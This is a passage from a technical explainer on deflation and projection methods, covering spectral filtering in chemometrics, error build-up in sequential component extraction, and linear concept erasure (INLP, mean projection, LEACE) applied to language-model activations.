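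An extreme case shows why. Let the spectra be pure noise, unrelated to y, with more wavelengths than samples. The analyst can then find a weight vector for any pattern of scores across the samples, including every pattern orthogonal to y. Removing all of those leaves

X = ycᵀ, with cᵀ = yᵀX / (yᵀy).

Each filtered spectrum is now the same vector c multiplied by that sample's response. If the analyst leaves out one sample and fits a regression to the others, the regression predicts the left-out response perfectly, because filtering has already put that response into the spectrum. The model would be useless on new samples. Removing only a few factors causes a milder form of the same error.

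The polyol results fit this pattern. Fernandez Pierna and colleagues computed the factors from all the calibration samples and then cross-validated the PLS model. Removing three factors reduced the cross-validation error by 12.5% but the test error by only 1%. With so few test samples, chance could account for some of the gap.

To avoid the error, the analyst has to refit the filter in every round of cross-validation, using only the training samples, and apply the saved weights and loadings to the held-out samples. EPO doesn't leak responses in this way if the nuisance directions come from separate objects. The same precaution applies to activations, because a researcher who uses the labels of all the prompts to decide which directions to remove, and then cross-validates a probe on the filtered activations, will overestimate the probe's accuracy.

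### Building known interferents into the regression

Sometimes chemists know the nuisance in advance, because they can measure the pure spectrum of an interfering substance. Skou, Hosseini and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonality constrained inverse regression to improve model selectivity and analyte predictions*, use such spectra as a constraint on PLS. If b is the regression vector, the prediction for a spectrum is

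x·b = y(sᵀb) + g(nᵀb) + noise·b.

Ideally sᵀb is 1 and nᵀb is 0, so the nuisance doesn't affect the prediction. Ordinary PLS achieves this only if the calibration data distinguish the two substances. Skou and colleagues showed this with three sets of 25 sugar solutions, using PLS to predict fructose in the presence of maltose. In the best set, nᵀb for maltose was −0.02. It was 0.51 in a set where the two concentrations were more strongly correlated, and 0.94 in a set where maltose varied less. In the last set, adding maltose raised the fructose prediction almost as much as adding the same molar amount of fructose.

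Their remedy changes the weight in each round of PLS to

w ∝ (I − nnᵀ/(nᵀn)) Xᵀy,

which forces b to be orthogonal to n. PLS components still deal with any unknown nuisances. In the running example, the constraint turns the first weight from (1, 0) into (0.707, −0.707), and a single component then predicts S perfectly. Projecting n out of all the spectra beforehand would give the same b, so the improvement comes from knowing n. Since b is already orthogonal to n, new spectra don't need filtering.

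In a simulation, the amounts of the substance and the nuisance had a squared correlation of 0.85. On test data like the calibration data, ordinary PLS had an error of 0.20 and the constrained version 0.23. When the average amount of the nuisance rose by one standard deviation, the error of ordinary PLS rose to 0.36, while the constrained version's stayed at 0.23. Ordinary PLS had used the nuisance as indirect evidence about the substance, which works only while the correlation holds.

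Skou and colleagues then predicted the concentration of a whey protein in samples from a dairy plant, with two other proteins as known interferents. They trained on 25 samples from normal production. Most of the 46 test samples had an extra dose of one of the proteins, which broke the usual correlations.

| Method | Calibration samples | Effect of the main interferent (nᵀb) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
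| Ordinary PLS | 25 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary PLS, with 15 dosed samples added | 40 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Constrained PLS | 25 | 0 | 0.33 |

The constraint helped more than the 15 additional samples. However, the test set favours the constraint, because most of its samples differ from normal production in exactly the way the constraint guards against.

### Contrasts that hold the target constant

Nobody can measure the pure spectrum of formality in a language model's activations, so a researcher has to estimate it, as EPO does for temperature. EPO requires differences between measurements that vary in the nuisance but not in the target. *Predicting Profile Soil Properties with Reflectance Spectra via Bayesian Covariate-Assisted External Parameter Orthogonalization* gets these differences by subtracting spectra of dry soil from spectra of the same soil when moist. *Correction of Temperature Variation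 with Independent Water Samples to Predict Soluble Solids Content of Kiwifruit Juice* estimates the effect of temperature from plain water, which assumes that temperature affects the spectra of water and juice similarly. For classification, Wise and colleagues suggest using the differences among samples of the same class.

For activations, the researcher could write pairs of statements that have the same truth value but differ in formality, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and run PCA on the differences without subtracting their mean. Projecting the leading directions out of all the activations would reduce the influence of formality on a truth probe, even if true statements in the main data set tend to be formal. If there are several nuisances, Boulet and Roger advise in *Pretreatments by means of orthogonal projections* combining all the unwanted directions into a single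 projection instead of removing them one at a time. A single projection also prevents later removals from reintroducing an earlier direction.

The method depends on the target being constant within each pair. A chemist who heats an apple knows that its sugar content stays the same, but rewriting a sentence in a formal style may also make its claim more precise or more cautious. Suppose S rises by 0.5 whenever N rises by 1 in the running example. The differences then lie along (1.5, 1) instead of (1, 1). After projecting out that direction, the remaining score is proportional to S − 0.5N, which still contains the nuisance.

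## Why the order of extraction matters and errors build up

Boulet and Roger advise combining all unwanted directions into one projection, which avoids having to choose an order. When an analyst handles directions one at a time, the order can change what remains in the data, how much variance each direction appears to explain, and how precise the later estimates are.

### Two directions in two orders

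Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) be two unit concept directions, about 53 degrees apart. An analyst has estimated both on the original data and wants to remove them from an activation (s, t).

1. Projecting out a leaves (0, t).
2. The score along b is now 0.8t. Projecting out b subtracts 0.8t × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (−0.48t, 0.36t).

The score along a was zero after step 1 but is −0.48t after step 2, so a removed direction has come back, as in Mackey's example with the identity matrix. In the other order, projecting out b leaves (0.64s − 0.48t, 0.36t − 0.48s), and then projecting out a leaves (0, 0.36t − 0.48s), which still varies along b. The two orders also leave different information, since the first result depends only on t and the second depends on both s and t.

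Removing the span of a and b gives (0, 0) in either order, because two fixed directions span the same plane whichever comes first. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation does this in one pass, while repeating the raw projections approaches (0, 0) gradually. Once a is gone, each further removal of b and then a multiplies the remainder by 0.36, the squared cosine of the angle between a and b. If the angle were 10 degrees, the factor would be 0.97 and the remainder would shrink very slowly.

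An analyst can also compute every subtraction from the original activation and add them up, as *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) does to remove several concepts from an image generator. The order then makes no difference, but this subtracts the shared part of a and b twice, leaving (−0.36s − 0.48t, 0.36t − 0.48s) in the example. The paper suggests making the directions orthonormal first. That would fix the problem if every subtraction were complete, but the method scales each concept's subtraction by how closely the activation resembles that concept. If Gram–Schmidt makes the directions orthonormal and the scales differ, the shared part gets the scale of whichever concept comes first, so the order matters again. According to *HOSE* (2026), which presents another method for image generators, unrelated concepts should overlap little, but related ones may interact when erased together.

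### Credit for the shared part

Gram–Schmidt removes the same plane in either order, but the order changes the two perpendicular directions it splits the plane into. Starting with a gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), while starting with b gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

For example, the activation (2, 1) lies halfway between a and b. Its score along each is 2, and its squared length is 5.

| | a first | b first |
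|---|---|---|
| Squared length credited to a | 4 | 1 |
| Squared length credited to b | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

The first direction gets credit for all the variance it shares with the second, which gets credit only for the variance it adds. If a data set varied only along (2, 1), an analyst could report that a explains 80% of the variance and b 20%, or the reverse, depending on which came first. Mackey's additional variance divides the credit this way, so the order changes the amounts for individual directions but not the total for a fixed set.

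### Directions refitted after each removal

So far, both directions were fixed in advance. But analysts often estimate the second direction after removing the first, and the order can then change which space is removed.

Mean-difference directions are an exception, because extracting them in either order removes the same space. Projecting the first direction, a, out of every activation also projects it out of the class averages, so the second concept's new mean difference is the old one minus its component along a. This new difference and a span the same plane as the two original mean differences, whichever concept comes first.

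Least-squares probes have no such guarantee. Suppose the activation is (s, t, s + e), where s, t and e are independent with variance 1. Concept A is s and concept B is 0.6s + 0.8t, so the original probes are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0).

If the analyst projects out A's probe first, (0, t, s + e) remains. The best prediction of B is now 0.8t + 0.3(s + e), because the third coordinate can partly replace the missing first one. B's refitted probe is proportional to (0, 0.8, 0.3), and projecting it out leaves data that vary only along (0, −0.35, 0.94). Starting with B instead leaves data that vary only along (−0.33, 0.25, 0.91), which is 40 degrees from the first result.

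| Order | Remaining correlation with A | Remaining correlation with B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.53 | 0.49 |

In this example, each concept is harder to read afterwards if the analyst removes it last rather than earlier. Researchers must also choose an order when they remove several linguistic properties from a language model one at a time.

### Data in several blocks

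Chemists often measure the same samples with several instruments, which gives one block of variables per instrument. Multiblock PLS computes a score for each block and combines these into a super score, which predicts the response. The analyst can then deflate with either kind of score. Worley and Powers (2015), in *A sequential algorithm for multiblock orthogonal projections to latent structures*, write the two options for block Xᵢ as

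Xᵢ − tᵢpᵢᵀ and Xᵢ − tpᵢᵀ,

where tᵢ is the block's own score, t is the super score, and pᵢ is the loading from regressing the block on whichever score the analyst uses.

In the running example, these options can lead to the poorer predictions and mixed blocks that Westerhuis and Smilde found, while deflating the response avoids both. Suppose the first block is S+N, the second is N, and the response is S. Only the first block covaries with S, so the first super score is S+N.

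| What the analyst deflates | Blocks after one component | Best prediction of S after two components |
|---|---|---|
| Each block with its own score | 0 and 0 | (S+N)/2 |
| Each block with the super score | 0 and (N−S)/2 | S |
| Only the response | S+N and N | S |

If a block has only one variable, its score is that variable, so the first method empties both blocks. This removes N from the second block before the prediction has used it, although N is needed to cancel the N in S+N. The second method keeps the necessary information but adds S to the second block, which did not contain it. The third method leaves the blocks unchanged. The residual response, (S−N)/2, then covaries only with the second block, and a joint regression on S+N and N predicts S perfectly.

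Worley and Powers explain that super-score deflation keeps the super scores orthogonal but allows the scores within each block to become slightly correlated. It also makes multiblock PLS equivalent to ordinary PLS on all the variables. Westerhuis, Kourti and MacGregor (1998) therefore recommend fitting the ordinary model first and then computing the block-level results from it. Multiblock PCA involves a similar choice of deflation method. *Deflation strategies for multi-block principal component analysis revisited*, by Hassani, Hanafi and colleagues, relates each method to the orthogonality of either the loadings or the scores.

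Sequential and orthogonalised PLS (SO-PLS) instead uses the blocks in a fixed order. *Green Multi-Platform Solution for the Quantification of Levodopa Enantiomeric Excess* uses it to combine measurements of a drug from two instruments:

1. Fit the response to the first block with PLS.
2. Regress the second block on the scores from step 1 and keep the residuals.
3. Fit the remaining error in the response to those residuals.
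4. Add the two predictions.

Step 2 removes whatever the second block shares with the scores from the first, so the shared part is counted toward the first block. For example, suppose two instruments both measure S, each with independent noise of variance 1. Together they explain 67% of the variance of S in either order, but whichever comes first explains 50% and the other adds 17%. The 17% therefore doesn't measure the quality of the second instrument, which is as good as the first.

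*A Multiblock Approach to Fuse Process and Near-Infrared Sensors* describes a related method, ROSA, whose result doesn't depend on the order in which the analyst lists the blocks. ROSA computes a candidate component from every block, keeps the one with the smallest prediction error, and deflates only the response. But each component still comes from a single block, so with two equally good instruments, which one got the larger share would depend on chance.

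### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering independent quantities from data assumed to be mixtures of them. FastICA, a popular ICA algorithm, searches for directions whose scores are far from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, because a mixture of independent quantities tends to be closer to normal than the quantities themselves. It first whitens the data, transforming them so that their covariance matrix is the identity. Orthogonal directions then have uncorrelated scores, so the analyst no longer has to choose between orthogonality and uncorrelated scores.

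The order still matters because the estimates contain sampling error. Deflation-based FastICA finds one direction, then searches for the next among the directions orthogonal to it. In *The squared symmetric FastICA estimator*, Miettinen, Nordhausen and colleagues (2015) note that a different order changes the estimates themselves as well as their sequence, and they calculate by how much.

When two components are estimated from a finite sample, each estimated direction includes a little of the other component. For a large sample size n, the variances of these two errors add up to about (2α + 1)/n, where α measures how hard a component is to estimate. In deflation, α depends only on the component extracted first, because the first direction fixes the second through orthogonality and any error in the first carries over.

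Suppose one component has a uniform distribution and the other has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. If FastICA measures departure from normality with fourth powers, α is 0.43 for the uniform component and 6 for the Laplace component. The paper's formulas then give:

| Method | Sum of the two variances, times n |
|---|---|
| Deflation, uniform component first | 1.9 |
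| Deflation, Laplace component first | 13.0 |
| Symmetric (joint) fit | 6.8 |
| Squared symmetric (joint) fit | 9.7 |

The two joint fits estimate both directions at once. The symmetric version maximises the sum of the components' absolute departures from normality, and the squared version maximises the sum of the squared departures. Both are better than deflation in the wrong order and worse than deflation in the right one. But a search for the least normal direction finds the Laplace component first, which is the wrong order here.

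*Independent Component Analysis for Compositional Data* (2020) notes that the order of extraction in deflation-based FastICA also depends heavily on the starting value. It describes a remedy, reloaded FastICA, which first estimates all the components with another method and then uses those estimates to choose the best order.

Deflation does worse in other cases. When two components have the same distribution, for example, either joint fit has half the variance of deflation. But when one component is Gaussian, the symmetric fit is always the least precise of the three methods. Miettinen and colleagues recommend the squared symmetric version overall but acknowledge that no method is always best.

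Errors in earlier directions don't have to ruin later ones if there is enough data. *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* (2023) proves that a method that uses deflation reaches the best possible rate of convergence when the sample size is at least on the order of d², where d is the number of dimensions. For activations with 5,000 coordinates, d² is 25 million.

### How errors spread through Hotelling's deflation

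Liao and colleagues bound the errors that build up when Hotelling's deflation uses approximate eigenvectors. They assume the matrix is symmetric, with distinct positive eigenvalues.

If the estimate of the first eigenvector contains an error, the analyst subtracts slightly the wrong matrix. The leading eigenvector of what remains then differs from the true second eigenvector, so even a perfect second search would return the wrong vector. The second search also adds its own error, and the next subtraction carries both errors forward.

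Let δᵢ be the new error from search i, and let gⱼ = λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁ be the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. For the last eigenvalue, the gap is the eigenvalue itself. The error in the k-th eigenvector is then at most

5 Σ (λᵢ/λₖ) ‖δᵢ‖ (3 + 2λᵢ₊₁/gᵢ₊₁) ⋯ (3 + 2λₖ/gₖ),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to k and the last term has no factors in brackets. The bound holds only if the errors are small enough to keep the accumulated disturbance below a twentieth of the smallest gap.

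Each later round multiplies an early error's contribution by another bracket. Each bracket is at least 5, because the gap cannot exceed the eigenvalue, and is large when two eigenvalues are close. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Then λⱼ/gⱼ is j + 1, so the bracket for round j is 2j + 5 (the paper prints 2j + 3). An error in the first eigenvector could grow by a factor of 5 × 5 × 9 × 11 × 13 × 15, or about 480,000, by the fifth eigenvector. To guarantee an error below 0.01 in the fifth, the first would have to be accurate to about two parts in 100 million.

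This is a worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller. Liao and colleagues also prove a second bound for power iteration, which finds an eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. In that bound, the factor per round is 8 no matter how close the eigenvalues are, although the gaps still affect other terms. High accuracy also takes fairly little computation, because each step of power iteration shrinks the error by a roughly constant factor. The number of steps needed grows only in proportion to the number of eigenvectors.

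More computation doesn't reduce error that comes from limited data. The sampling error of a mean-difference direction typically falls with the square root of the number of examples, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. The bound doesn't cover such directions, but a small angle between two of them has a similar effect to a narrow gap. If two unit-length concept directions are 10 degrees apart, the part of the second that is perpendicular to the first has a length of only 0.17. Gram–Schmidt rescales this part to length 1, which magnifies errors by a factor of up to about six.

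### The span is more stable than its axes

Allen-Zhu and Li (2016), in *LazySVD*, are more optimistic about extracting directions one at a time. Their algorithm uses projection deflation and keeps each new direction orthogonal to the earlier ones. They prove that the error grows at most linearly with the number of directions, and that only the eigenvalue gap after the last extracted direction matters. They note that many authors had thought this approach "not a good idea" because its running time seemed to depend on every gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. In their experiments on four large data sets, it was almost always faster than methods that compute all the directions together.

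This doesn't contradict the bound for Hotelling's deflation, because Liao and colleagues want each eigenvector to be accurate, while Allen-Zhu and Li recover only the space that the leading eigenvectors span.

Individual eigenvectors can be much less stable than the subspace they span. Suppose three uncorrelated coordinates have variances 1, 0.99 and 0.1, and the estimated covariance between the first two is wrong by 0.01. The first eigenvector turns by 32 degrees, but the plane of the first two eigenvectors does not change. If the same error affects the covariance between the second and third coordinates instead, the plane tilts by only 0.6 degrees. A researcher can therefore reliably delete a set of components even when the individual components are too unstable to interpret.

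Later work has extended this approach. *What is a Sketch-and-Precondition Derivation for Low-Rank Approximation?* (2025) proposes another one-by-one method that depends only on the last gap and also relies on an orthogonalisation step. Liao, Su and Kyrillidis (2025), in *Provable Model-Parallel Distributed Principal Component Analysis with Parallel Deflation*, assign each component to a separate computer. Each computer subtracts the current estimates of the earlier components from the original covariance matrix, improves its own estimate, and sends it to the others. When an earlier estimate improves, the computers handling later components recompute theirs, so early errors don't become permanent. The components still have a fixed order of priority, but their computations can overlap.

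### Fitting all components together

The more radical remedy is to fit all the components at once. Cory-Wright and Pauphilet do this for sparse PCA in *Sparse PCA With Multiple Components*. They look for the orthogonal directions that together explain the most variance with a limited total number of non-zero coordinates. Deflation may miss these directions. In tests on artificial data, the joint approach identified the right variables 2–8% better than leading deflation methods, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, which accounts for both true and false discoveries.

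On the pit props data, six jointly extracted components with 24 non-zero coordinates in total explained 81% of the variance. Cory-Wright and Pauphilet compare this with less than 70% in previous studies that used twice as many non-zero coordinates. But Mackey's generalised deflation had already reached 82.2% with at most 24. The 81% and 82.2% figures are not directly comparable, because Mackey measured variance along orthogonalised directions, which need not be sparse. The joint method's clear advantage on these data is that its sparse directions are themselves orthogonal.

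Even when the coordinates that could be non-zero were fixed in advance, a general-purpose solver routinely took more than two hours to find the best orthogonal directions for the 13 pit props variables. One of the paper's faster methods searches for one component at a time, as deflation does, and penalises overlap with the others. It cycles through the components repeatedly, raising the penalty until the directions are nearly orthogonal. Its main difference from deflation is that it can revise the first component after finding the last. For problems with two or three components and hundreds or thousands of variables, the paper's methods found solutions provably within about 1–5% of the best possible.

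With joint fitting, the analyst still has to choose whether the directions should be orthogonal or have uncorrelated scores. The earlier example with stock returns showed that this choice can change which companies form a component.

Fitting the components jointly can also leave the individual directions undetermined. In ordinary PCA, the total variance along two orthogonal directions depends only on the plane they span, so every rotation within the plane fits equally well. Extracting the components in order resolves this by requiring the first to have as much variance as possible. A joint fit needs another criterion. Sparsity can determine the directions unless the components use the same variables, and departure from normality can determine them unless more than one component is Gaussian.

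A researcher who has used labels to estimate the loadings of two concepts can also compute both scores together, without choosing an order, by regressing each activation on both loadings. With a and b as the loadings, the activation (2, 1) equals 1.25a + 1.25b, so both concepts get the same score. But the squared scores no longer add up to the squared length. Each concept accounts for 1.56 of the total of 5, and the remaining 1.88 comes from their overlap. Gram–Schmidt assigns this overlap according to the order of extraction, while the joint regression leaves it unassigned. The scores also depend on having the right list of concepts, since adding a third one that overlaps with a or b could change both.

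## Removing one concept by repeated projection or in one step

Removing directions one at a time can delete more than intended, even when the target is a single concept. This matters for concept erasure, which edits activations so that probes can no longer detect a concept in them. Researchers use erasure to keep gender out of a classifier that sorts biographies by profession, for example, or to test whether a model relies on a concept. An influential early method projects out one probe direction after another. Newer methods need only one step because they choose a direction that suits the kind of subtraction.

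### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The analyst supplies a set of activations, a label for each one and a number of rounds. The method then works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the current activations.
2. Project the classifier's weight vector out of every activation, so that this classifier can no longer tell the classes apart.
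3. Return to step 1. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is projection deflation with a probe direction. Ravfogel and colleagues compare it to partial least squares (PLS), but INLP finds each direction by training a classifier, with any loss function, and removes that direction instead of using it for prediction. If the loss is convex and each classifier starts from zero weights, every new direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so later steps cannot reintroduce removed directions. The INLP code also handles cases where these conditions don't hold, because it recomputes a single projection from all the directions found so far.

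The paper's main experiment was an attempt to remove gender from word vectors. It used the 7,500 words furthest toward "he" on the line from "she" to "he", the 7,500 furthest toward "she", and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier initially separated the male and female words perfectly, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns its directions from data, reduced the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", reduced it only to 80.7%. However, a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds.

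The running example, (S+N, N) with label S, shows why one round is often not enough. The least-squares probe is (1, −1), and projecting it out leaves

(S/2 + N, S/2 + N).

Both coordinates are now proportional to S+2N, a remainder that Jin and colleagues also derive. Its variance is 5, of which S contributes 1, so a new probe can still predict a fifth of the variance of S. The remaining data vary only along (1, 1), so the second round has to remove that direction, which leaves every point at (0, 0). INLP has then erased both S and N, although N is unrelated to the concept.

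### When a linear probe has nothing to find

The one-step methods rest on a theorem about linear guardedness, the state in which no linear probe predicts the label better than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that for class labels the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function.
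- Every class has the same average activation.
- Every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with the label.

Equal class averages are enough because the loss is convex, so replacing each activation with the average of its class cannot raise a linear probe's expected loss. If all the averages are equal, the probe then gives the same answer for every input, which means the original probe was no better than a constant guess. If the averages differ, a constant guess is not optimal for logistic regression, because adding a small weight along the difference would reduce the loss. The covariance condition is equivalent, since a coordinate's covariance with a class indicator is the probability of the class times the gap between the class average and the overall average. For a continuous label such as S, the theorem covers only squared loss.

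Let c be the vector of covariances between the coordinates and a single label. If an edit multiplies every activation by a matrix P, the new covariances are Pc, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when Pc = 0. For an orthogonal projection, Pc = 0 only if c lies in the space that the projection removes. INLP therefore has to continue until c lies in the span of its probe directions. For a two-class label, c points along the difference between the class means, so starting with that direction takes only one round.

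*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed this method and called it mean projection. With more than two classes, it removes one fewer direction than there are classes. INLP becomes mean projection if its classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest average.

In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) developed spectral attribute removal (SAL), a version for labels with several parts. SAL computes the singular value decomposition of the matrix of covariances between coordinates and labels. This gives orthogonal directions in activation space, ordered by how strongly they covary with the labels, and SAL projects out the first k. Shao and colleagues choose k by looking for a large drop in the singular values, but the guardedness theorem implies that k must equal the rank of the matrix,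 because a smaller k would leave a direction that still covaries with a label.

For one two-class label, the rank is 1 and SAL is the same as mean projection. Yet when Shao and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, deleting the first direction did not affect a linear classifier's accuracy, which fell to 50.2% only after they deleted the second. This may be because the vectors did not have mean zero, so the first direction could have reflected the average of all the words instead of the difference between the genders.

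### Matching the direction to the subtraction

Mean projection succeeds in one step where INLP fails. Both use orthogonal projection, but along different directions. INLP's probe direction works with score deflation, so the problem is its combination with orthogonal projection. The table shows what each combination of direction and deflation method leaves of (S+N, N), and how much of the variance of S a linear probe can still predict.

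| Direction | Projection | Score deflation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | (0, N): 0% | (0, (N−S)/2): 50% |
| Least-squares probe, (1, −1) | (S/2+N, S/2+N): 20% | (N, N): 0% |

The same pattern holds for any single label, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that C, the covariance matrix of the activations, is invertible and that c is not zero. The least-squares probe is then C⁻¹c. Both kinds of subtraction replace an activation x with

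x − (w·x)v,

where w is the chosen direction and v is w/(wᵀw) for projection and the loading, Cw/(wᵀCw), for score deflation. After the edit, the covariance with the label is

c − (wᵀc)v.

This can be zero only if v is parallel to c. If v is parallel to c, say v = kc, the covariance is always zero. That is because wᵀv = 1 for both kinds of subtraction, so wᵀc = 1/k and (wᵀc)v = c. The edit therefore works exactly when the vector it subtracts is parallel to c. The four combinations subtract along these vectors:

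| Direction w | Subtraction | Vector subtracted, up to scale | Covariance with the label becomes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Projection | c | always |
| C⁻¹c | Score deflation | CC⁻¹c = c | always |
| c | Score deflation | Cc | only if c is an eigenvector of C |
| C⁻¹c | Projection | C⁻¹c | only if c is an eigenvector of C |

If c is an eigenvector of C, then c, Cc and C⁻¹c are parallel and the four edits are identical. Otherwise, projection works only with the mean difference, and score deflation works only with the least-squares probe. Projecting out the weights of a logistic regression or a support vector machine, as INLP usually does, therefore also fails unless those weights are parallel to the mean difference.

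Either mismatched pair can leave most of the variance of S predictable, depending on the data. If N had a variance of 9 instead of 1, score deflation with the mean difference would leave 90% predictable, and projecting out the probe would leave 3%. If N had a variance of 0.01, score deflation would leave 1% and projection would leave 96%.

### Least-squares concept erasure

Belrose and colleagues looked for the linear edit that achieves guardedness with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. They call their solution least-squares concept erasure (LEACE):

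r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation and W, the inverse square root of C, whitens the data. Q projects onto the direction Wc, or onto several such directions if the label has several parts, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The method finds the part of the whitened activation that covaries with the label, converts it back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

For a single label and data with mean zero, substituting W = C^(−1/2) simplifies the formula to

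r(x) = x − c · (cᵀC⁻¹x)/(cᵀC⁻¹c).

LEACE is score deflation with the probe w = C⁻¹c. The score is cᵀC⁻¹x, and the loading Cw/(wᵀCw) equals c/(cᵀC⁻¹c). Their product is the term that LEACE subtracts.

The connection also explains why the change is as small as possible. The covariance between any linear function u·x and the probe's score is uᵀCC⁻¹c = uᵀc, which is also the function's covariance with the label. So a linear function of the activation is uncorrelated with the label exactly when it is uncorrelated with the probe's score. The smallest edit that makes a coordinate uncorrelated with a score is to regress the coordinate on that score and keep the residual. LEACE does this separately for each coordinate, so it is the smallest linear edit however the analyst weights the coordinates.

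In the running example, LEACE subtracts (S, 0), which has a mean squared length of 1, while mean projection subtracts (S+N, 0), which has a mean squared length of 2. LEACE leaves (N, N), keeping the N in the first coordinate that mean projection deletes. Belrose and colleagues use an equivalent example, with the coordinates swapped, to show that orthogonal projection is not the smallest edit.

The smallest change can still remove information the analyst needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds the condition that the edit must not change the covariances between the activations and a second label, which represents the task. Such an edit still subtracts a multiple of c but uses a different score to set the multiple. If the task in the running example is to predict S+N, the activations' covariances with it are (2, 1). LEACE reduces them to (1, 1).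 Subtracting (S−N) times (1, 0) keeps them at (2, 1) and leaves (2N, N), which contains no S, but the mean squared change is 2 instead of 1.

LEACE can also make an activation longer, which orthogonal projection never does. If S = −1 and N = 1, the activation (0, 1) becomes (1, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the activations at some layers of some models grew without limit. They solved this by mixing LEACE with SAL whenever the edit would increase the total variance. The mixture still achieves guardedness, because both matrices send c to zero. LEACE also requires an estimate of C, while mean projection requires only the class averages.

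An analyst who knows the label of every input to be edited can change the data even less by regressing the coordinates on the label instead of the probe's score. Belrose and colleagues call this Oracle LEACE. It makes no difference in the running example because the probe predicts S perfectly.

### What the extra rounds remove

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the word-vector experiment with mean projection. A single projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on male and female words to 50.6%, a level INLP took 14 rounds to reach. The table compares the side effects of one mean projection with those of 35 rounds of INLP. A word's "neighbours" are the three words whose vectors are closest to its own.

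| | Mean projection | INLP, 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a small neural network on gender | 81.6% | 85.0% |
| Neighbours changed, 40 random words | 8 of 120 | 43 of 120 |
| Neighbours changed, 22 given names | 24 of 66 | 56 of 66 |
| Correlation with human similarity ratings (0.373 before) | 0.385 | 0.489 |

INLP's apparent advantage in the last row probably comes from reducing the number of dimensions and has little to do with gender. Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested that the word vectors contain a large gender component that human judgements of similarity ignore, so that removing it improves the match. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues noticed that most of the increase came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when a linear classifier could barely detect gender any more. They therefore tried removing random directions instead, chosen to follow the overall variance of the data.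 One mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave an average correlation of 0.478, with 95% of the runs between 0.46 and 0.50. Eight rounds of INLP followed by 27 random projections gave 0.486, so the later rounds of INLP had about the same effect as removing random directions.

This is a problem for researchers who use INLP to study what a model does with a concept, because they may attribute the effects of the extra deletions to the concept. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) tested INLP on text classifiers that did not use the concept, so removing it should have had no effect. But the activations became shorter from round to round, which indicates that INLP was removing other features.

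The gap between the methods is larger when the label has many classes. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, with 18 categories, from the activations of the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. In a separate test, they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A classifier that predicted the person's profession was 79.3% accurate before the edit and 78.1% accurate after they retrained it on the edited data.

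### Labels hidden in the edited data set

All of these methods compute the edit from the labels, so applying it to the same inputs leaves a trace of the labels in the data. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, proves this for mean projection using leave-one-out cross-validation. The test sets one input aside, computes the class averages from the others, and assigns the left-out input to the class with the nearer average. After mean projection, this classifier misclassifies every input except those equally close to both averages.

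For example, suppose that along some remaining direction the "yes" inputs have scores of 1 and −1 and the "no" inputs have scores of 2 and −2. Mean projection guarantees that the two averages are equal, and here both are 0. Leaving out the "yes" input at 1 moves the "yes" average to −1, while the "no" average stays at 0. The left-out input is closer to 0, so the classifier assigns it to "no". In general, removing an input shifts its class's average away from it, and because the two averages were equal, the other class's average is now closer.

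Johansson found the same tendency with INLP on product reviews with positive and negative labels. With word counts as the representation, cross-validated accuracy fell to zero almost immediately. With BERT's activations, accuracy took more rounds to fall but also dropped well below chance. Inputs tended to have nearest neighbours with the opposite label. An algorithm that sorts inputs into groups of dissimilar members could often recover the original labels perfectly, especially when there were far more coordinates than inputs. The algorithm also worked on random data with random labels, where there was no concept to remove.

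If there are more coordinates than inputs, one can calculate the classes directly from the edited activations. Before the edit, the activations typically satisfy no linear equation, except that they may add up to zero. Mean projection adds an equation by making the averages of the two classes equal. So in any weighted sum of the edited activations that equals zero, all members of a class have the same weight, and solving for the weights shows which inputs belong to the same class.

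Chemists ran into a related error when filtering spectra before cross-validation made their models look too accurate. Here the leak pushes accuracy in predicting the concept below chance. Both errors disappear if the analyst computes the edit from separate data. The trace also matters little if the edited data are used only to train a model that should not rely on the concept. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to publish the edited data without revealing the labels.

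### What linear guardedness leaves open

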